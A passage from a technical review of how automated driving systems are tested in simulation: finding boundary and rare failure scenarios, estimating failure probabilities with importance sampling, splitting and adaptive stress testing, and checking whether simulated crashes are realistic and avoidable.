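where $F$ gives the next state. States well inside the set are easy, and states on its boundary leave almost no room for error. For cruise control, the state consists of the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. The program picks the other values and solves for the remaining one that puts the state on the boundary. It also works out how the car ahead should accelerate and brake to push the system towards a violation.

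Chou and colleagues found violations in several classical controllers and in Comma AI's open-source driving software. But the boundary depends on their model's assumptions that the car ahead brakes at no more than 0.97 m/s² and that the following car can brake at nearly 8 m/s². A gap that is just safe in this model could be too short to prevent a collision if the driver ahead made an emergency stop.

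Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to merging and crossing, with formulas simple enough to work out by hand. The ego vehicle is $x_e$ metres from the point where its path meets a priority road and is travelling at speed $v_e$. Another car approaches on that road at the speed limit $v_l$, and a stationary car waits beyond the meeting point. The ego vehicle can either wait or accelerate through, and accelerating is safe only if the other two cars are at least this far from the meeting point:

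$$\hat{x}_a = v_l \, T(x_e, v_e), \qquad \hat{x}_f = B\big(V(x_e, v_e)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the meeting point while accelerating, $V$ is its speed on arrival, and $B$ is its braking distance from that speed. The approaching car's distance also has an upper limit, $v_l x_e / v_e$. Beyond it, the ego vehicle could pass first without changing its speed, so a pass would prove very little.

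Suppose the ego vehicle is 14 metres away at 5 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4.5 m/s². It arrives after two seconds at 9 m/s and needs 9 metres to stop. With a speed limit of 15 m/s, the approaching car should start between 30 and 42 metres away, so there is no need to search the whole range of distances. At 25 metres the right decision is to wait, and at 50 metres the ego vehicle doesn't have to react.

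This construction sets up the conflict reliably because the other cars follow their paths whatever the ego vehicle does, but it can't make the ego vehicle proceed. In the lane-change tests, Autoware and two end-to-end models, MILE and TransFuser, never changed lanes from any starting state, even when there was plenty of room. Testers who wanted to study a lane change by one of these systems could not have produced one by adjusting the distance.

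When the systems did go, they often misjudged the gap. At crossings with yield signs, seven of the eight autopilots had accidents or other safety failures around the switch from waiting to going in 47.5% to 71.5% of tests. For merging, the range across all eight was 0.8% to 31.5%. Li and colleagues deliberately chose tests near the critical distances, so these rates don't measure how often the failures would occur in ordinary traffic. The formulas cover only one conflict at a time, and testers have to measure $T$, $V$ and $B$ for each system, so the team also explored the area around each calculated point.

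### Using the planner's own structure

The list of conditions can also come from a modular planner's code. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) read the code of Apollo's planner. The planner first classifies the traffic situation as one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. Each scene consists of stages, and each stage runs a series of smaller tasks. The code permits 80 transitions between scenes, including those in which the scene stays the same.

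The team could test only 30 of the 80 transitions. Most of the others needed map information that the simulator lacked, such as yield signs and parking spaces, and some required a change to Apollo's settings. The team combined the 30 transitions with movements of one other vehicle to make 712 starting scenarios. An evolutionary search then expanded these into 20,635 tests.

The planner's structure determines only where this search begins. After that, the fitness function rewards closeness to the other vehicle and poor lane-keeping, so it does not measure distance to a chosen branch. The tests exercised 63.22% of the decisions in the code the team measured, which excluded unreachable code and scenarios outside their scope.

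One of the missed parts shows that varying the traffic alone cannot reach some conditions. When Apollo turns right at traffic lights, it is meant to stop, creep forward and then drive through. It skips the creeping stage if its speed after the stop exceeds a threshold. With the vehicle settings that Kim and colleagues used, the speed was always above that threshold, so no test reached the creeping stage. Reading the code revealed the reason.

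The search found 520 hazardous behaviours, which the team traced to 15 causes. Some depended on very precise conditions. In one, the car planned a new route just after its front had crossed the line at a stop sign. Apollo makes a car stop by placing a virtual wall ahead of it, and only the stop-sign scene can remove that wall. Because the car was already over the line, the planner classified the scene as ordinary lane following, so the wall stayed in place and the car never moved again.

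In another case, Apollo refused to change lanes because the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart and the code allowed at most 3.8. Branch distance would have shown the testers this 8-centimetre gap directly. They would have had to change the map or the threshold to close it, since other vehicles' movements don't affect lane width.

In nine-hour comparisons, the full method found ten distinct bugs and random testing found four. Removing either the structured starting scenarios or the evolutionary search reduced the count to seven. The lead over random testing is large, but with such small counts, the three-bug difference between the full method and the reduced versions could easily change in another run.

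### Choosing a level of risk

Sometimes the target is a degree of danger instead of a particular event. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, built a generator with one adjustable setting, $\omega$, between 0 and 1. It searches for scenarios that maximise

$$G = \left( A^{\omega^2} + N^{(1-\omega)^2} \right)^{e^{\omega(1-\omega)}}$$

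where $A$ measures danger, from collisions and the shortest time to collision, and $N$ measures how closely the scenario resembles recorded traffic. Both run from 0 to 1. At $\omega = 0$, the exponent turns the danger term into a constant, so only realism counts. At $\omega = 1$, only danger counts.

Across five driving systems and six traffic situations, the share of scenarios that ended in an accident rose from 7.03% at a setting of 0 to 29.28% at 0.5 and 41.72% at 1. The setting can therefore be used to adjust the accident rate, but its effect depends on the system and the situation. At the highest setting, Apollo had accidents in 38% of its scenarios and InterFuser in 56%. Apollo's rate at that setting was only 15% for one type of cut-in. A team that wants accidents in a fifth of its scenarios would have to calibrate the setting for each system and each situation.

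Testers looking for one type of collision can make it less likely by raising the level of danger. Yan and colleagues sorted Apollo's collisions into 18 types by direction and relative speed. The lowest and highest danger settings each produced 15 types, but not the same 15, and one type appeared only at the two lowest settings.

### Placing the car or the message

Testers can set the condition directly instead of searching for an input that produces it. With state placement, they start the car in the state they want, for example at the mouth of an alley at 20 km/h. Koopman and Wagner's fault injection changes a value inside the software. To test what happens when perception mistakes a cyclist for a sign, testers put a cyclist in the simulation and change its label to "sign" in the message that perception sends to the planner. The planner then receives the wrong label every time, and testers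 don't need to find an image that fools the network.

Testers should vary how long the error lasts, because a planner may tolerate a wrong label for a fifth of a second but not for two seconds. They also have to inject the error early enough in the chain to reach the prediction module. If the planner receives "sign" while the prediction module still receives "cyclist", the planner may avoid the cyclist anyway because it still has the cyclist's predicted path.

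Yan and colleagues used the same kind of interface for a different purpose. The link between Apollo and CARLA delivered sensor data with errors and long delays, so they switched off Apollo's perception and sent it the simulator's true positions instead. This made the tests more reliable but limited them to planning and control.

Giving the planner true positions can also remove the condition that causes a failure. In one of the collisions that Kim and colleagues analysed, perception did not reliably detect a stopped vehicle until it was about 20 metres away. Apollo could still have stopped, but its path optimisation kept it from braking at full strength. If the planner had known the vehicle's true position from the start, it would have had more time and might have stopped smoothly, leaving the braking fault undiscovered.

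### States that the car may never enter

Placing a car directly in a chosen state can change how it drives, even when the car has driven through that state before, which seems the safest case. When Li and colleagues restarted eight autopilots from such a state in their determinacy tests, all eight accelerated differently than before, and seven braked differently. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it slowed down through 27.5 m/s from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres.

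Restarting a simulation partway through a run can turn a safe crossing into a collision. CARLA's built-in autopilot started 11.05 metres from a crossing at 5 m/s and got across ahead of an approaching car. On the way, it reached 6.3 m/s after 2.7 metres. When it was restarted from that position and speed, with the approaching car where it had been at that moment, it accelerated more gently and the two cars collided. The autopilot's behaviour evidently depended on more than position and speed. Controllers may also keep recent commands or errors in memory, and a restart that omits these creates a situation that never occurred in the original run.

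Testers can reduce this problem by placing the car some way before the junction and letting it drive the last part. A longer run-up gives the software more time to build up its usual internal state, but also makes the car more likely to miss the target. The team can shorten the run-up only as long as the car's speed, acceleration and planned path at the junction match those from a few complete approaches.

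A state that the car has never driven through is harder to judge. Chou and colleagues prove that a controller could keep the car safe from their boundary states, but they give no evidence that the car would reach one. Software that always keeps a generous gap may never come near the boundary. Similarly, testers could force Apollo into its creeping stage and find a fault there, but the car would never run that code with the settings that Kim and colleagues used, so the fault would matter only if someone changed them.

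Injection can therefore show how the car handles a condition, but not how often the condition arises. For the mislabelled cyclist, it makes sense to inject the error before searching for an image that causes it. If the planner keeps a safe distance however long the wrong label lasts, the team can give that search a low priority. If a half-second error leads to a collision, the team should check recorded drives for errors of that length, then search for a street scene in which the real perception software makes the same mistake.

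## Sampling rare failures and estimating how likely they are

Error injection and collision searches can't show how often a failure would happen in traffic. To estimate this, engineers need a traffic model, $p(x)$, which gives the probability of each scenario $x$. A scenario includes the behavior of other drivers and the size of the sensor errors. The failure probability $P$ is the total probability of all scenarios that end in failure. Testers can use the same methods to estimate how often the car would enter the alley by counting those runs instead of failures.

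In plain simulation, testers draw $N$ scenarios from the traffic model and divide the number of failures by $N$. For rare failures, the typical relative error of this estimate is about $1/\sqrt{NP}$, so a relative error of $\varepsilon$ requires

$$N \approx \frac{1}{P\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. To estimate a probability of one in a million to within 10%, testers need about 100 million runs. At 28 seconds each, the time a cut-in took in the SimFusion experiments, one computer would be busy for about 89 years.

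Such numbers are feasible with a very simple simulator. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated a car crossing a junction while another car approached from one of four directions. A computer cluster ran the simulations for three weeks. For the rarest kind of collision, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 failures, or 1.45 in a million. The team had set the sensor errors very high to get enough collisions. The standard deviation of these errors, taken at face value, was about 2.6 units of length on a road with lanes 0.04 units wide. The resulting failure rate is a good benchmark for faster methods, but it does not estimate how often any real car would fail.

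### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a second distribution, $q(x)$, in which failures are more common. To correct for this, it gives each run a weight:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard in one drive in 1,000, and the car then crashes one time in 100, so $P$ is one in 100,000. Testers could make the driver brake hard in half of their runs. Each of those runs would have a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 10,000 runs, they would expect about 50 crashes, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000, with a relative error of about 14%. Plain simulation would need five million runs for the same precision.

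The ideal $q$ would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal $P$, so a single run would give the exact answer, but testers would already have to know $P$ to build this distribution. In practice they use an approximation, which must be able to produce every failure that the traffic model can produce. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) also states this condition.

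### Learning where to sample

The cross-entropy method, which Burbano and colleagues used to search for misleading signs, can find a suitable $q$ automatically. Here, testers fit each new distribution to the most dangerous few per cent of the previous batch of scenarios, weighted as above.

For example, suppose a scenario has one random value, the gap when another car cuts in. The gap follows a bell curve with a mean of 30 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres. The car crashes if the gap is below 10 metres, which happens about three times in 100,000. In the first round, the testers keep the smallest 1% of gaps, which average 16.7 metres, and centre the next round's distribution on that average. In that second round, 9% of runs crash. The weighted average gap in those crashes is 8.9 metres, and when the distribution is centred on that value, about 59% of runs crash.

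*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied this method to the movements of a single car changing lanes. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used it in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) to test whole driving systems on two kilometres of simulated Californian motorway with five other cars. They trained networks to imitate human drivers in public traffic recordings, then let the method vary 404 of the networks' weights and each car's starting position, direction and speed. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision. Under the learned distribution, the other cars boxed in the car being tested, and those behind it were 20% faster.

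It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, but the cost of learning reduces this advantage. For a LiDAR-based driving system, O'Kelly and colleagues estimated how often the time to collision fell to 0.14 seconds or less:

| Method | Estimate per million runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation, 100,000 runs | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | 19.8 | 8.9 |
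| Plain simulation, 1.3 million runs | 12.4 | 3.1 |

The cross-entropy figure excludes the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs in which the method learned where to sample. Plain simulation would have had a standard error of about 4.5 with all 600,000 runs. The method was more worthwhile for a camera-based system with a network like DAVE-2, where learning took only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs and the simulations were about 15 times slower.

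### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting needs no weights. Testers define a series of levels between ordinary driving and a crash, such as shorter and shorter times to collision. They save the state of every run that reaches the first level, make copies of it, and continue each copy with fresh random behaviour by the other drivers until some copies reach the second level. If $P_j$ is the share of runs that get from one level to the next, then

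$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P_j, \qquad \varepsilon^2 \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1 - P_j}{N P_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of runs per stage. The second formula assumes that all the runs are independent. With six stages and a probability of 0.1 at each, $P$ is one in a million. A relative error of 10% then requires $54/N = 0.01$, or 5,400 runs per stage. That makes 32,400 runs in total, most of them covering only part of a drive, instead of 100 million.

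Copied runs share a history, so they are not independent. If every run in the last stage descends from three early ones, the testers have explored only variations on three situations, and the true error is larger than the formula gives.

Splitting also depends on restarting a drive from a saved state, and in Li and colleagues' tests, restarting could turn a safe crossing into a collision. Testers can avoid this by slightly changing the surviving scenarios and rerunning them from the beginning, but these runs take longer.

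### The most likely path to a failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the random events at each step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or a sensor error. If the events end in a failure, the program earns more reward the more likely they were. Lee (2018) demonstrated the method on an aircraft collision avoidance system in *Adaptive Stress Testing*.

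Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ -\log(1 + M(a)) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. $M(a)$ measures how far the chosen events $a$ are from their expected values, in standard deviations. A step with no surprises costs nothing, while a step with $M = 3$ costs about 1.4. The large penalty makes the program find a collision first, and the small ones then push it towards a more plausible collision.

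The paper compared deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network, with a learning method that builds a tree of possible action sequences. With one pedestrian near the kerb, the network took 800,000 simulator steps and the tree search took 491 million. With two pedestrians, the network took 1 million and the tree search 1.61 billion. The gap was much smaller when a single pedestrian started further back, at 800,000 steps against 1.85 million. The paper's claim that the network needed less than 1% of the steps therefore holds in only two of the three cases. The tree-search figures also cover 100 separate searches. In all three cases, the network found a more likely collision than the tree search did.

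Only one of the three collisions revealed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they were on the road; the pedestrian was to blame in the other two. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, likewise found that AST tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the method found a wider range of failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed the earlier network's need for access to the simulation's internal state and for a separate search for each starting condition.

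AST is better suited to deciding which failure to examine first, and it does not estimate $P$. The most likely single path to a crash might have a probability of one in 100 million, while a million other paths, each 100 times less likely, add up to one in 10,000.

### Dense reinforcement learning

During most of a drive, nothing other drivers do affects whether the car crashes, so a program that learns from every moment gets very little useful information. Feng and colleagues' dense reinforcement learning (2023) drops those moments. Michigan Engineering (2023) describes it as training the networks that choose manoeuvres only on safety-critical data. A poster by Liu and his co-authors claims that the resulting traffic makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient, which would reduce a job of 100 million plain runs to between 1,000 and 100,000 runs. They also used augmented reality to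 test a real car running Autoware on two test tracks.

This speed-up is not directly comparable with the factor of 2 to 20 that O'Kelly and colleagues reported, because the possible gain grows as failures become rarer. But altering only the critical moments helps importance sampling by making the weights vary less between runs. A run's weight is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose a sampler shifts a random value by half a standard deviation at each of 100 steps. The logarithm of the run's weight then has a standard deviation of 5, so two fairly typical runs can differ in weight by a factor of 148, and a few runs may determine the estimate. If the sampler shifts the value at only four steps, the factor is 2.7.

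According to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the method requires fewer test miles while keeping the testing unbiased. "Unbiased" here can only mean that the estimate is correct on average for the assumed traffic model. The researchers mainly modelled moving objects and road geometry, so the estimate wouldn't include, for example, the effect of fog on a camera.

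### A test on a commercial truck

Researchers first demonstrated most of these methods on weak driving models. Koren and colleagues tested a version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead, and acknowledged that their version was unsafe. Wang and colleagues also used the IDM in their junction study.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the testers added errors to that vehicle's perceived position. In plain simulation, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000 runs, which is still compatible with a failure probability of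 up to about 0.15%. Torc Robotics, the truck's developer, supported the work, and three of its staff are co-authors.

After training, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other method tested, diffusion-based failure sampling, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. The method trains this model on the sequences of sensor errors that brought the vehicles closest together, draws new sequences from it, and repeats.

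Neither percentage is a failure rate for the truck, because both methods chose the errors to cause a crash. AST's collisions were also extremely improbable, with an average log-probability of −2,870. The diffusion model's failures averaged −1,491 and were about as likely as ordinary runs. That difference is a factor of around $10^{600}$ in probability, although differences in run length may account for part of it. The diffusion model's nine collisions are therefore more informative. Warner and colleagues judged four unavoidable and attributed five to the planner.

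When the team moved the cut-in five metres closer or further away, the same trained AST program still caused a crash in all 100 runs at each distance. That consistency would appeal to someone designing an aimed test, but the program caused the crashes with errors that a real sensor would practically never make.

### When a whole kind of failure goes unsampled

Sensitivity can undermine an estimate. Suppose the car in the braking example has a second fault: in ordinary traffic, with nobody braking hard, a rare combination of positions makes it swerve into another vehicle once in 100,000 drives. The true failure probability is then two in 100,000. Half of the 10,000 runs contain ordinary traffic, so the testers have only about a 5% chance of seeing the swerve. If they don't see it, they will again report one in 100,000 with an error of 14%. The small error makes the estimate look precise, although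 it is half the true value.

If the team does see the swerve once, the estimate jumps to 21 in 100,000, because an ordinary run has a weight of about 2 and so a single swerve adds 20 in 100,000. The method is still unbiased, since the estimates with and without the swerve average out to the right answer, but a team that uses the method once gets a figure that is either too low or far too high.

In a learned driving system, failures like the swerve may occupy thin or separate regions surrounded by inputs that look harmless. A sampler that learns from near misses moves away from these regions. In the earlier search for a dangerous cut-in, for example, the cross-entropy method or splitting, if guided by time to collision, could discard the plateau of safe timings and never reach the crashes beyond it.

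The results of O'Kelly and colleagues contain a possible sign of this. They compared cross-entropy with plain simulation at eight danger thresholds across the two driving systems. Cross-entropy gave the lower estimate at seven, and at two the difference was about 2.5 standard errors. The thresholds overlap, so these are not eight independent checks, but a sampler that underrepresented one kind of dangerous event would produce this pattern.

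Wang and colleagues could measure what their samplers missed because they had failures from plain simulation for comparison. Coverage is roughly the share of the true failures that resemble at least one generated sample. Their version of the cross-entropy method used a single bell-shaped distribution.

| Other car comes from | Failures per million plain runs | Cross-entropy: runs that fail | Cross-entropy: coverage | Diffusion: runs that fail | Diffusion: coverage |
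|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 0% | none | 21.3% | 80% |
| West | 21.7 | 0.7% | 24% | 0.9% | 43% |
| East | 92.5 | 1.4% | 38% | 1.6% | 78% |
| North | 757 | 1.3% | 48% | 0.5% | 90% |

For cars from the south, the failures were so scattered that the cross-entropy method found none. For cars from the north, the method produced more failures than the diffusion model but covered about half as much of their variety, so a high failure rate can be a sign that a method is missing some kinds of failure. The diffusion model also missed more than half of the variety for cars from the west. The team needed 50 million plain runs to find this out, which is too many for a detailed simulator.

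Testers can partly address the problem by running a separate search for each situation. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that when one model had to learn collisions with cars from all four directions, the frequent ones from the north dominated, so the researchers trained a model for each direction. Another partial remedy is to use methods designed to give estimates with guarantees, as in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) and *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021).

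A simpler precaution is to draw a fixed share of the runs from the unaltered traffic model. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how much one unexpected failure can affect the estimate. But these runs reveal unexpected failures no faster than plain simulation does. Out of 100,000 runs, 10,000 would come from the unaltered model, and they would have a 1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a million drives.

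AST is also harder to use with an unrepeatable simulator, because Koren and colleagues assume that replaying the same actions leads to the same state. CARLA often doesn't guarantee this. Importance sampling can still work if the simulator's variation between runs is equally likely under $p$ and $q$, but the estimate then includes failures caused by the simulator.

### Starting from real crashes

Testers can use crash records to find kinds of failure that no sampler has reached. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) started with 2,295 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, collected by the US road-safety regulator. They removed reports with redacted descriptions, leaving 1,911, and kept the 235 in which both vehicles were driving straight or turning, because their simulator could reproduce those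 movements.

They grouped these crashes into 20 clusters by road type, movements, roadworks and description text. For each cluster, a language model wrote a short account of a typical crash and turned it into a runnable scenario. Of the 20 scenarios, 17 matched the cluster's road type, movements and roadworks. Four of the 20 caused a collision immediately. The language model adjusted the other 16 once to make them more dangerous, and in 14 of them the vehicles came closer together. The driver under test was again an IDM. It kept a safe distance from cars driving straight, but it had side collisions and often hit traffic cones. A search based on the distance to other vehicles would probably miss the collisions with cones.

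The records can't give a failure probability, because they leave out the drives that ended safely. Nine of the 235 crashes, or 3.8%, happened at roadworks. That would make roadworks about four times as dangerous as average if they accounted for 1% of all driving, but safer than average if they accounted for 10%. Parashar and Fan also dropped 88% of the crashes that had a description, mostly because the simulator couldn't reproduce them, and when a description contained no useful detail, the language model invented a plausible crash.

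### How much depends on the traffic model

Even a perfect sampler can only give the failure probability for the traffic model it started from. In the cut-in example, the crash probability is about 3 in 100,000 when the gaps have a standard deviation of 5 metres, and 43 in 100,000 when it is 6 metres. A team with only a few dozen recorded cut-ins might have trouble telling which standard deviation is right. A few hundred would be enough to tell, but the crashes depend on extreme gaps, which may not appear even in this larger sample and may not follow the same bell curve.

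Assumptions about how long sensor errors persist can matter even more. Warner and colleagues calculate the probability of a sequence by adding up the log-probabilities of its steps, which treats the error at each step as independent of the last. Under that assumption, the chance that 20 errors in a row all exceed one standard deviation in the same direction is about one in $10^{16}$, but it is about 16% if a misaligned sensor makes the same error every time. They intend their noise model as an upper limit, so that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe, but that may not hold for a sensitive planner, which could tolerate a large brief error and still react badly to a small lasting one.

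O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probability estimate is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate, but argue that the method still finds dangerous scenarios when the model is inaccurate. That is a reasonable defence of the scenarios, but the estimate would still be unreliable. Their simulated drivers also learned from recordings of people driving among other human drivers, and people may behave differently around an automated car.

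With importance sampling, testers can check how much the assumptions matter without running new simulations. They replace $p(x)$ in the weights with another plausible traffic model and recalculate the estimate from the existing runs. If the result ranges from 3 to 43 in 100,000 across plausible models, more simulation won't narrow that range, and the team needs better data on how drivers cut in.

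## Whether the inputs found are realistic and the failures real

Suppose a search finds a scenario in which the car hits a cyclist at the mouth of an alley. This result can mislead the team in four ways. The cyclist may have moved in a way no real cyclist can. The cyclist may have appeared so late that no driver could have stopped. The simulator may have given the tyres too little grip. Or the car may stop in time when the team stages the same scene on a real road, for reasons nobody has worked out.

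*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. It distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that don't recur in reality, from false confidence, which arises when a simulator misses a real failure. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, while false confidence leaves a fault in the car. Most checks on found failures aim to remove false alarms, but one that is too strict also discards real faults.

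### Inputs that could not occur

A validity filter rejects inputs that could not occur. The simplest filters apply fixed rules, for example that two vehicles may not overlap, a car may not brake harder than its tyres allow, and a road may not bend more tightly than design guidelines permit. These rules miss impossible inputs that nobody anticipated. A learned validator is a model trained on real inputs that rejects inputs that differ too much from them. It can be used on camera images, for which nobody can write complete rules, but it may also reject a real scene of a kind missing from its training data.

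Riccio and Tonella studied the problem across test generators in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022). Their earlier experiments with DeepJanus show how much filtering the inputs can change the conclusion. The better-trained network rarely failed on roads that met American design guidelines, but without that filter the team could have reported many failures for it.

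Validity also depends on how the change could come about. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, presented published test methods to 21 practitioners at one carmaker. The practitioners doubted that optimised pixel changes in video frames correspond to anything a real camera would record. They took a printed pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt much more seriously, because they had seen clothing colours make perception software miss part or all of a pedestrian. The optimised T-shirt is no more likely to appear on a street than the optimised pixels, but other clothes that cause similar failures do appear there.

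### Crashes that no driver could have avoided

A physically possible scenario can still reveal nothing about the software if the collision could not have been avoided. In the tests of the commercial truck, the testers judged four of the nine collisions from the diffusion model to be unavoidable.

*Dynasto* builds a test of avoidability into the search. A reinforcement-learning program drives one other vehicle and tries to cause a collision with the ego vehicle. After each collision, temporal-logic rules examine the run and reject it if the other vehicle cut in too close, braked when it was already too close, or accelerated behind the ego vehicle in the same lane. Within a lane, "too close" means closer than

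$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2b} + v_f \tau + d_{\min}$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles, $b$ is the braking both can manage (5 m/s²), $\tau$ is the reaction time (0.2 seconds) and $d_{\min}$ is a margin of 5 metres. If the ego vehicle follows at 25 m/s and the other vehicle is doing 20 m/s, the safe distance is 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres. If both are doing 25 m/s, it is only 10 metres.

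At that speed, 10 metres is a gap of 0.4 seconds. Software that reacts within 0.2 seconds can stop in time, but a person who takes one second to react would need 30 metres. The search may therefore count a crash as avoidable even though no human driver could have avoided it. That is a defensible standard for software, but anyone who reports a share of "avoidable" crashes should also give the reaction time and braking they assumed.

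Adding a genetic search over starting positions and speeds produced 60% to 70% more valid failures than the reinforcement-learning program alone, with the same budget of 4,000 test executions. An older program that earned the same reward for every collision found fewer valid failures than an ordinary genetic algorithm. The choice of reward therefore affects how many valid failures a search finds. The study doesn't report what share of all collisions the rules rejected, so it's unclear how much of an unfiltered search is wasted. The experiments used a two-dimensional simulator, two vehicles and two small driving networks.

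The rules can also reject genuine faults, because they apply to the whole run up to the collision. For example, the other vehicle might speed up behind the ego vehicle, overtake it and later slow down gently, and the ego vehicle might fail to brake and hit it. As written, the rule about accelerating from behind would discard this crash. The developers calibrated their rules on 50 hand-labelled scenarios, which may be too few to reveal such cases.

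Testers can also check whether a crash was avoidable by rerunning the scenario with another planner in the ego vehicle, or by searching directly for a path that avoids the crash. If a planner can't avoid it even when given the other vehicle's future movements, no driver could have. But finding an escape doesn't show that a driver could have avoided the crash, since the escape might require swerving before anything looked wrong. A fairer test gives the second planner only the information available at the time.

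### Failures that the simulator caused

Testers replay failures in another simulator to find those caused by the first simulator's own errors. In the MultiSim experiments, more than half of the failures found by searching in one simulator did not recur in all three. Testers first have to repeat each test within one simulator, because a flaky test may give a different result in the second simulator by chance.

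Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with a real car. Methods that combine simulators have often not been tested on real roads either. Digital siblings, for example, combines the predictions of several simulators, but its developers judged the result against a digital twin of a small-scale vehicle, which is itself a simulation.

They also recommend changing one part of a simulation at a time to see whether the test result changes. Sharper images may not affect the driving, but a small timing error can reverse the result of a test in which the car only just stops. For the cyclist at the alley, the team could vary tyre grip by 10% and the sensor delay by a few hundredths of a second. If the crash occurs only at one exact grip value, it reflects the tyre model more than the driving software.

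### Tests that pass on a real road

The most direct check is to stage the scene on a track. Fremont and colleagues, whose work the review covers, specified scenarios in a simulator and then ran matching ones with a real vehicle. The full result of such an experiment is a table with four cells. Here is one with invented numbers for 100 scenarios:

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
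| Fails in simulation | 12 | 8 |
| Passes in simulation | 4 | 76 |

Eight of the 20 simulated failures (40%) are false alarms. Only four of the simulated passes (5%) are wrong, but they make up a quarter of the 16 real failures. Because track time is expensive, a team may want to stage only the scenarios that failed in simulation. It could then fill in only the top row and would not find the four failures that the simulator missed.

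Published research contains little of this data. Of the 235 studies, 132 compared simulation with reality directly, but many of them compared images, detections or speeds. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that report all four cells and separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark. Until such benchmarks exist, nobody can give a general rate at which simulated driving failures recur on a road. Most published attacks failed when tested with printed signs on commercial cars, which shows that the rate can be low.

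Passing one track test doesn't prove that the simulated failure was false, either. A real fault may cause a crash in only some attempts, or the crew may have placed the dummy cyclist slightly out of position.

A vehicle-in-the-loop test is a compromise between simulator and track. A real car drives on an empty track or road while software adds virtual vehicles to its sensor data or its planner's input. The test uses real brakes, tyres and delays, and a collision with a virtual cyclist does no harm. But the cyclist's appearance is still simulated, so the test provides stronger evidence of a braking fault than of a perception fault.

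### Traffic priors and guided diffusion

Learned generators try to produce plausible scenarios in the first place instead of filtering them afterwards. A traffic prior is a model trained on recorded driving that estimates how likely the vehicles in a scene are to move in a given way. STRIVE, which Rempe and colleagues published in 2022, uses a prior that turns a short list of numbers, $z$, into paths for all the vehicles in a scene. The search adjusts $z$ instead of moving the vehicles directly. In simplified form, it minimises

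$$C(z) = d(z) - \lambda \log p(z)$$

where $d(z)$ is the distance from a collision with the ego vehicle, $p(z)$ is the prior probability, and $\lambda$ sets how much plausibility counts. The other vehicles therefore keep moving roughly like recorded traffic while they close in. A further search looks for a path by which the ego vehicle could have escaped, which tests avoidability as well.

Diffusion models offer another way to do this. With guidance, each of the steps that turn noise into a traffic scene also includes a push towards greater danger $D(x)$, so the finished scenes follow approximately the distribution

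$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\lambda D(x)}$$

Song and colleagues describe one such generator, SafeMVDrive. A vision-language model picks the vehicle that could become most dangerous, and a diffusion model trained on real driving generates collision and near-collision paths for it. Another model then turns the result into video from several cameras.

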